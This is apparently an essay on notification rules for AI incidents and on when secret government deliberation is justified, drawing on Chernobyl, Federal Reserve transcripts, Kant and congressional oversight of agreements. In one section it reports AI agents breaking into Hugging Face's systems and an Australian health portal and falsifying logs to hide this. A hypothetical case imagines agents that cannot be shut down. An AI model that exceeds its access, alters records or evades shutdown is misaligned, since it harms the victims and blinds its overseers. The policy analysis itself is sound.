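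The Soviet government was embarrassed by the Chernobyl accident and had no fear of a mistaken war to push it to disclose what had happened. A reactor there exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the following afternoon but did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination from abroad, and Swedish officials began asking questions. The Soviet government made a brief announcement that evening, almost three days after the explosion. By then, people in several countries had been exposed to the fallout without knowing that they should take precautions.

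Governments adopted a convention on early notification five months after the Chernobyl explosion. If a nuclear accident may send radioactive material across a border and endanger people in another state, the country must promptly tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. Receiving governments can use the information freely unless the sender gives it in confidence. The convention does not require a government to tell its own citizens, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

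### What the US-China AI channel would report

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 needs similar rules. Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested what might trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought governments might report an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

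| | US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Early notification convention, 1986 | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | Nuclear incidents or warning-system alarms that could create a risk of war | A radioactive release that could endanger people in another country | Still open: suggestions include break-ins by AI agents and serious harm |
| Who sends it? | Either government, mainly by hotline | The government responsible for the site, directly or through the IAEA | Either government, probably after a company reports to it |
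| Could others detect the event themselves? | Sometimes | Usually, by measuring radiation | They may notice the damage but not its source |
| Must a government tell its own public? | No | No | Still open |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face, during a safety exercise. Triolo's threshold would cover this attack, but Chan's probably would not, because the attack did not close a hospital or shut off power. Beijing would still want to know, since similar agents might break into a Chinese company's systems next. A threshold based only on harm would often delay the warning until it was too late to prevent the harm.

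If the threshold is too low, officials will receive a notice about every minor break-in and will soon stop reading the notices carefully. The governments could require an immediate notice when an agent is still active and could reach the other country, and discuss contained incidents at regular meetings. The United States and the Soviet Union divided the work similarly between the hotline and the commission.

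Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but a victim may find it hard to apply. A government that ordered an attack could claim that an AI agent had escaped, and a government that suffered an accident might struggle to prove it. Each side would need to decide in advance what evidence to give the other, such as the time the developer shut the system down.

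That evidence could reveal too much, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A detailed notice about an escaped agent might show a rival what the newest models can do and which defences they can defeat. A question about a suspected attack would reveal what the victim could detect. Graybeal warned the Senate that Soviet officials could use the commission to learn how well American intelligence worked. Triolo told VOA that the AI channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

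### The companies have to report first

Triolo said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. He also suggested staffing the channel with technical experts, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. They could judge an incident quickly but would need a direct line to people with the authority to act. Sisson thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

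Existing reporting rules were not written for this purpose. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That deadline is much shorter, but the rule is aimed at organisations whose own networks are affected, so a company whose AI agent has broken into someone else's network may not think it applies.

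Even a strict deadline would not help until the developer knew what had happened. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A 15-day limit starting from that discovery would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended.

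The agents had also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA, so an AI developer may depend on records that its own system has altered. At Chernobyl, by contrast, Swedish instruments could detect the radiation even while the Soviet government delayed an announcement. Victims of an AI attack therefore also need a way to report to the channel, because they may be the first to notice the attack even if they cannot identify its source.

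### The Australian portal

VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. This case is harder than the Hugging Face case because the victim was a foreign government outside the US-China channel.

Whether the delay in such a case is reasonable depends on when the developer discovers the breach, when it tells the affected government, and when that government tells the public. The time before discovery depends on how well the developer monitors its agents. After that, any delay is a choice by the developer or the government.

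There is little security reason to keep such a breach from Australia's government, because Australia is a close ally that already exchanges intelligence with the United States. Warning it would reveal much less to a potential enemy than notifying Beijing would. A company might want a few hours to confirm that its agent was responsible, and it might also fear lawsuits and bad publicity. But those are the company's own reasons to delay, and the people running the portal need the warning to check their systems and close the gap.

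The public can reasonably wait a little longer, since an early announcement could reveal an unrepaired weakness to other attackers. The wait should be short if the breach exposed personal records, because people cannot watch for fraud or blackmail until they know. Australian privacy law generally gives an organisation up to 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, and requires it to tell the people affected if serious harm is likely. But an agency cannot assess a breach it does not know about, so a late warning from the developer delays the warning to everyone else.

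The public learned much more about the attack on Hugging Face on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Readers could compare the outside reports with OpenAI's own. Such reports help explain what went wrong, but they come too late to serve as warnings. For warnings, the 1986 convention is a better model than the hotline, because it requires a government to notify every country that may be affected, including those with no special channel to it.

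## When closed deliberation is justified

A late warning about an AI incident may leave people uninformed for weeks, but a secret decision about nuclear weapons or AI can expose them to danger for years without their ever learning about it. Defenders of closed deliberation usually argue that people reason better in private. That may be true, but reasoning well does not entitle a committee to decide how much risk to impose on people who never agreed to bear it.

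### What an audience does to an argument

The political theorist Simone Chambers argued in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that publicity can both improve and spoil a debate. A speaker with an audience has to state her reasons clearly and appeal to interests her listeners share. But a large audience also rewards flattery and slogans, and makes it embarrassing to admit doubt. In private, people can examine each other's reasons more patiently, though they may accept reasons that nobody outside the room would.

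The political scientist David Stasavage modelled why representatives posture in public. If voters are unsure whether a representative is on their side, he has a reason to repeat their opinion publicly even when he knows something that counts against it. Voters then learn little from his speeches and keep the opinions they started with. In private, he loses nothing by saying what he knows, and his colleagues can change their minds without anyone accusing them of betrayal.

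The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret. An essay from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes the argument that secrecy made compromise easier. Voters dislike representatives who change position, but they saw only the final text and could not tell which delegates had done so.

Jon Elster compared the 1787 convention in Philadelphia with the French assembly of 1789–91. He thought that the secret debates in Philadelphia were better argued than the public ones in France, where speakers tried to please the spectators. But he also saw a benefit in having an audience. A speaker can't openly say that a proposal would make him rich, so he has to claim that it would help everyone, and he may then have to accept changes that fit the claim. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". For example, a minister who wants to exempt one favoured company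 from a rule might have to defend the exemption as help for small firms, and then grant it to the company's small competitors too.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that nothing survived once the staff erased the tapes. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) recounts that most members discovered in October 1993 that the archives held typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years, and it later extended the policy to new meetings.

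The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) tested whether members became less willing to disagree. The paper examined what members said, because those who objected in discussion often voted with the chairman anyway. After 1993 members voiced less dissent, both about interest rates and about the committee's "bias", its signal of where rates might go next.

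Hansen and his co-authors used software that sorts words into topics to study the same change in more detail. They compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after it, following the 19 members then in office. These are their results for the part of the meeting in which members debate what to do about interest rates:

| What they measured | Average change, all members | Change for newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience |
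|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | +17% (not statistically significant) |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | −1% (not statistically significant) | +3.5% |

The averages could mislead because staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections, and because members discuss different things in a recession than in a boom. Comparing newcomers with veterans in the same meetings avoids most of this problem. Newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations, since outsiders know less about them. They seem to have responded by reading longer prepared statements and avoiding arguments.

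Publication also had a benefit. Early in the meeting, when members report on the economy, newcomers cited more numbers and raised topics that their colleagues had not. Other members, especially Greenspan, took up newcomers' topics more often than they had before publication. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the incentive to prepare was at least as strong as the pressure to conform.

They measured what members talked about, not whether the committee set better interest rates. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred rate change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, so a well-prepared newcomer may influence the discussion without affecting the result.

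Members could also have moved their real arguments to private conversations outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman would visit governors in their offices before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But the results were stronger when Hansen and his co-authors looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, who mostly work outside Washington and had fewer chances for such conversations.

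The meetings stayed closed throughout, so these studies compare permanent secrecy with delayed publication. Jürg Steiner and three colleagues compared public with closed debate more directly in *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), using speeches from the German, Swiss, British and American legislatures. They scored the justification for each demand from zero (no reason given) to three (fully developed), and also scored appeals to the common good and respect for opponents' arguments.

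Speakers justified their demands more fully in public sessions and showed opponents more respect in closed committees. These findings partly support both Elster and Chambers. However, the sessions differed in more than their audience. Committees are smaller and usually discuss a bill before the public debate, while members can still change it.

### From committee rooms to talks between rivals

Unlike rival delegations, central bankers work for the same institution and share a legal mandate, though they may disagree about interest rates. If an American negotiator admitted in closed talks that his government could accept fewer inspections, journalists and voters wouldn't hear him, but the rival delegation would, and he would have given away his bargaining position.

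The Federal Reserve studies therefore apply more directly to discussions inside each government, where officials work out what their own country should do. The studies also assume that the people in the room know the subject. When Nixon and Kissinger kept their own experts out at SALT I, they could not get the benefit of private discussion among people who did.

Elster's argument is also weaker for international negotiations. A member of parliament speaking in public has to offer reasons that the whole country might accept, because the whole country is listening. A negotiator speaking in public mostly worries about his domestic audience, which may reward him for ignoring the other country's interests. Publicity could therefore lead him to make more patriotic arguments without making them any fairer to the other country.

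In Stasavage's model of international bargaining, negotiators who bargain in public have a reason to take tough positions to impress people at home, which makes the talks more likely to fail. But when voters suspect that a negotiator doesn't share their aims, privacy lets him pursue his own. The case for closed talks therefore depends partly on whether people have another way to check what their government wants.

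The evidence moderately supports holding discussions in private while officials are still exploring what they might accept, and arguing in public once they have a proposal to defend. No one has done a study like the Federal Reserve comparison for arms talks.

### Who may be left out of the decision

Better reasoning would not answer someone who objects that nobody asked her. Immanuel Kant offered a test for such cases in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). His argument runs roughly as follows:

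1. Anyone who acts in a way that affects other people's rights is following some general rule, which Kant calls a maxim.
2. If he could not announce the rule without wrecking his own plan, it must be because everyone else would resist.
3. Everyone would resist only because the rule threatens them all with injustice.
4. An action is therefore unjust if its rule cannot survive being announced.

One of Kant's examples is a ruler who promises to help another state but privately reserves the right to break the promise whenever his country would benefit. If he announced this, no state would make an agreement with him. Kant recognised that the test can show that a rule is unjust but not that it is just. A very powerful state can openly declare an unjust rule and follow it, because nobody is strong enough to stop it.

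The third step is the weakest, because publicity can ruin a fair plan. If tax inspectors announced a surprise visit, businesses could tidy their books beforehand. But inspectors can announce that they make surprise visits, so the test still works if one applies it to the rule rather than to each action. A government can likewise say openly that it explores agreements in private and publishes the results, but it cannot say openly that it will falsely tell its legislature it conceded nothing.

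Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson thought secrecy could not be justified just by guessing what the public would accept, because the officials who want secrecy would be the ones guessing. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), they start from the premise that a government owes citizens reasons for decisions that bind them, and that citizens can't challenge reasons they never hear. They also accept that some policies citizens would support can work only in secret, so they propose that citizens and their representatives openly debate which kinds of secret to allow. A particular secret is then acceptable if it falls under a rule that people had a real chance to reject.

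The US Constitution contains such a rule, requiring each house of Congress to publish a journal of its proceedings except for parts that "in their Judgment require Secrecy". According to the Scholars Strategy Network, congressional committees usually drafted bills behind closed doors for two centuries, while the final votes of individual members went on record. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, similarly treats secrecy and transparency as complementary.

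A rule may also let officials judge their own need for secrecy, as the constitutional wording does for each house. And foreigners endangered by an American decision have no say in a rule that Americans adopt openly. Chinese citizens cannot freely contest their own government's secrecy rules, so in an agreement between the two countries, at most the American side would have this kind of public approval.

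Robert Dahl examined a broader case for excluding the public in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought Americans had in practice handed nuclear strategy to a small group of experts and officials, whom he compared to Plato's guardians. The argument for this arrangement is that nuclear decisions require unusual knowledge that only a few people have, so those few should decide.

Dahl agreed that most citizens knew little about nuclear strategy, but he denied that experts knew enough to rule. Decisions about how much risk of war to accept to defend an ally, and whose cities to endanger, are partly moral, and physicists and generals have no special training in moral judgement. Experts also knew less about the facts than they seemed to, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Citizens could reasonably delegate work to specialists, but only if they could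 still check it and take the power back.

It is hard to see how citizens could do this when most have barely heard of the treaty. Dahl proposed assemblies of about a thousand randomly chosen people who would study one issue for perhaps a year. Such an assembly could hear some evidence in private. *Secret Government* (2021) makes a related argument that representatives in legislatures deliberate best behind closed doors if outsiders can hold them to account and careful rules govern who takes part.

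### When exposure is itself the danger

The strongest argument for secrecy is that telling people about a danger can bring it about. Suppose two nuclear powers discover that a third country could fool both of their missile-warning systems. If they announced the flaw before repairing it, the third country might exploit it. Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey might likewise have fallen through if it had leaked during the Cuban missile crisis. Consulting people does them little good if it leads to their deaths, and most would probably vote for a rule that allowed secrecy in such cases.

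But the officials who estimate the danger are often the ones whom disclosure would embarrass. Suppose citizens have agreed to allow secrecy when disclosure would carry more than a 3 per cent chance of disaster. Of ten secrets, two carry a 5 per cent chance and eight carry a 1 per cent chance. An impartial official would keep only the first two secret. An official who overestimates every danger by 3 percentage points would keep all ten secret, and would never find out that he was wrong about eight of them, because he would never see what happened when they were disclosed.

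In 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold argued before the Supreme Court that newspapers would endanger national security by publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He lost, and in 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of such a threat from the publication, and that officials who classify documents mostly worry about embarrassment. One case doesn't show how often such warnings are false, and few other cases can be checked, because the documents stay secret when the government wins.

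Bjola objects to judging secret diplomacy by its results alone, because that would permit anything as long as a breakthrough seemed near. He proposes that diplomats consider how grave and how likely the evil they want to prevent is, decide in advance what they will not do, check whether another channel could work, and ask whether secret talks might make matters worse. These are sensible questions, but someone else should check the answers, because a diplomat who already wants secrecy will tend to answer in favour of it.

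### Who checks, and how well

One way to oversee secret decisions is to brief a few legislators. American law lets a president, in extraordinary circumstances, tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert operation. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice-president that he could not properly evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the rules prevented him from consulting his staff. Such a briefing lets the opposition know about a programme but gives it little chance to find mistakes.

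Reporting international agreements to Congress should be a broader check, since Congress does not vote on most of them. Executive agreements have made up well over 90 per cent of American international agreements since the late 1930s. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after a subcommittee discovered that presidents had made military base and aid agreements without telling legislators. The Act required the State Department to send Congress the text of every agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its taking effect.

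Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith sued the State Department for the cover memos that accompany executive agreements, to find out how well the transparency rules for these agreements had worked (*The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, 2020). They received 5,689 memos, which the department certified as its complete unclassified record for January 1989 to January 2017. Only 31 per cent of the memos matched an agreement in the government's public database. From 2006 to 2013, officials reported about 40 per cent of agreements late.

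They also compared the memos with a private collection of agreements that State Department lawyers considered more reliable than their own. More than 2,300 agreements in it had no memo, including 80 of the 353 on nonproliferation. Some of these were treaties or minor documents that the law did not cover. Others may have reached Congress even though their memos were missing from the files. For example, the department had misfiled the memo for a 2014 agreement that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan. Hathaway and colleagues still concluded that well over a thousand agreements should have gone to Congress and apparently had not.

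Even the agreements that reached Congress got little attention. Staff there said they had no time to review the reports carefully, and none had checked whether the laws officials cited authorised an agreement.

Congress strengthened the Act in 2022. The State Department must now report agreements every month, both after they are signed and after they take effect, and publish most of them within 120 days. For the first time, the law also covers important non-binding deals. Lawfare calls the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran probably the most prominent example of a president using a non-binding agreement to avoid the old requirement.

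*International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the new system. The State Department reported 311 agreements and non-binding deals between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. Auditors estimated that it met the publication deadline only about half the time. It also had no reliable way to tell whether other departments had sent it everything. This independent review is useful, but auditors who work from a list of reported agreements can't count the unreported ones.

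The law still has large gaps, which the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes:

| Type of American commitment | Must Congress receive it? | Must the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding executive agreement | Yes | Usually |
| Binding agreement with classified contents | Yes | No |
| Important non-binding deal made under the State Department's authority | Yes | Usually |
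| Non-binding deal made under military or intelligence authority | No | No |
| Spoken non-binding deal | Unclear | Unclear |

The exemption for military and intelligence deals may cover many agreements. According to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Police Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when Hathaway and her co-authors sued for them. The amended law lets the senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee demand a non-binding deal that would otherwise seem too minor to report. In April 2025 a senator used this power to ask for the American arrangements with El Salvador for detaining deported people, and the secretary of state later submitted the text. But she could ask only because the secretary had announced that the arrangements existed.

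Delayed publication eventually lets anyone read the record, so oversight doesn't depend on a few overworked legislators. The length of the delay matters a great deal. Federal Reserve officials know that the public will see their words in five years, when many of them will still have careers to protect. American law allows up to 30 years for the State Department's official history of foreign policy, by which time voters can no longer punish anyone responsible. Arms negotiators may need more than five years if a treaty is still in force, but someone outside the negotiating team should decide on any extension.

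Outside reviewers can change an agency's decision to withhold information. A panel drawn from several American agencies hears appeals from people whose requests for classified documents were refused. In most of the cases it has decided, it has released at least part of what the original agency wanted to withhold.

### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose American and Chinese officials meet quietly to find out whether their governments might exchange methods for testing AI. They make no promises, and either government can drop the idea, so nobody has yet lost a chance to object. Both governments could openly announce a rule that allows such meetings, so the talk passes Kant's test. Early publicity might also push each side into a position it would then have to defend.

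Secrecy becomes harder to justify if the officials start to settle terms. By the time a legislature sees a nearly finished agreement, the officials may have ruled out options it would have preferred. They should therefore bring in specialists and inform the relevant legislative committees before drafting begins, even if the public hears later.

Suppose an American president announces that China will let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres. He says he gave nothing in return, but he has privately promised Xi that he will stop enforcing part of the export controls. Senators who praise the agreement don't know what he conceded, and companies may be obeying or breaking a rule without knowing that the government no longer enforces it.

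This fails Kant's test, because no president could announce a policy of misleading Congress about what he gave up in his agreements. It would probably fail Gutmann and Thompson's test too. The president could have negotiated privately and then published both sides of the bargain. He would have risked losing the vote, but that risk does not justify hiding the terms from the people voting on them.

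The answer is less clear if the president made the promise during a military crisis and publicity would probably have led to war. He could have good reason to hide it for days or weeks. He should still tell congressional leaders and any ally whose security the promise affects, leave a written record for his successor, and set a date for disclosure. American law might not require any of this, because the reporting rules may not cover a spoken, non-binding promise.

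In the last case, engineers in both countries discover that a new training method produces AI agents they cannot reliably shut down, and that a small team could copy the method on rented chips. The two governments agree to halt both projects and say nothing, because every other laboratory would learn from an announcement that the method works. Secrecy is about as well justified here as it can be. Governments could openly adopt a rule allowing secrecy in such cases, and legislators could debate the rule without mentioning any particular method.

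Officials could also keep less secret than the two governments might like. They might announce that they had stopped a project for safety reasons and withhold only the method. If the announcement itself would reveal too much, they could stay silent for a few weeks while they warned the laboratories most likely to make the same discovery. A longer silence might not last, because hundreds of employees would know that their work had stopped. Other countries would also need some warning, because people there would be in danger if someone else found the method.

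Congress would learn of the halt if the president made it a binding agreement. He could then legally keep classified text from the public, and the original 1972 Act allowed a president to send sensitive agreements to just two committees under an order of secrecy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. But if he made a non-binding deal under military or intelligence authority, he would not have to report it to anyone. Congress should require a report on agreements this important, whatever their legal form.

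People excluded from a secret decision have less reason to complain if it stops a dangerous project than if it starts one. They lose whatever benefits the project would have brought, but they aren't exposed to a new risk. Restarting the project would expose them to one. If two governments secretly agree to halt their projects, each may watch the other closely enough to catch cheating, but if both wanted to resume, neither would have a reason to object, and nobody else would know to object. A secret agreement to halt should therefore say from the beginning that the projects cannot restart in secret.
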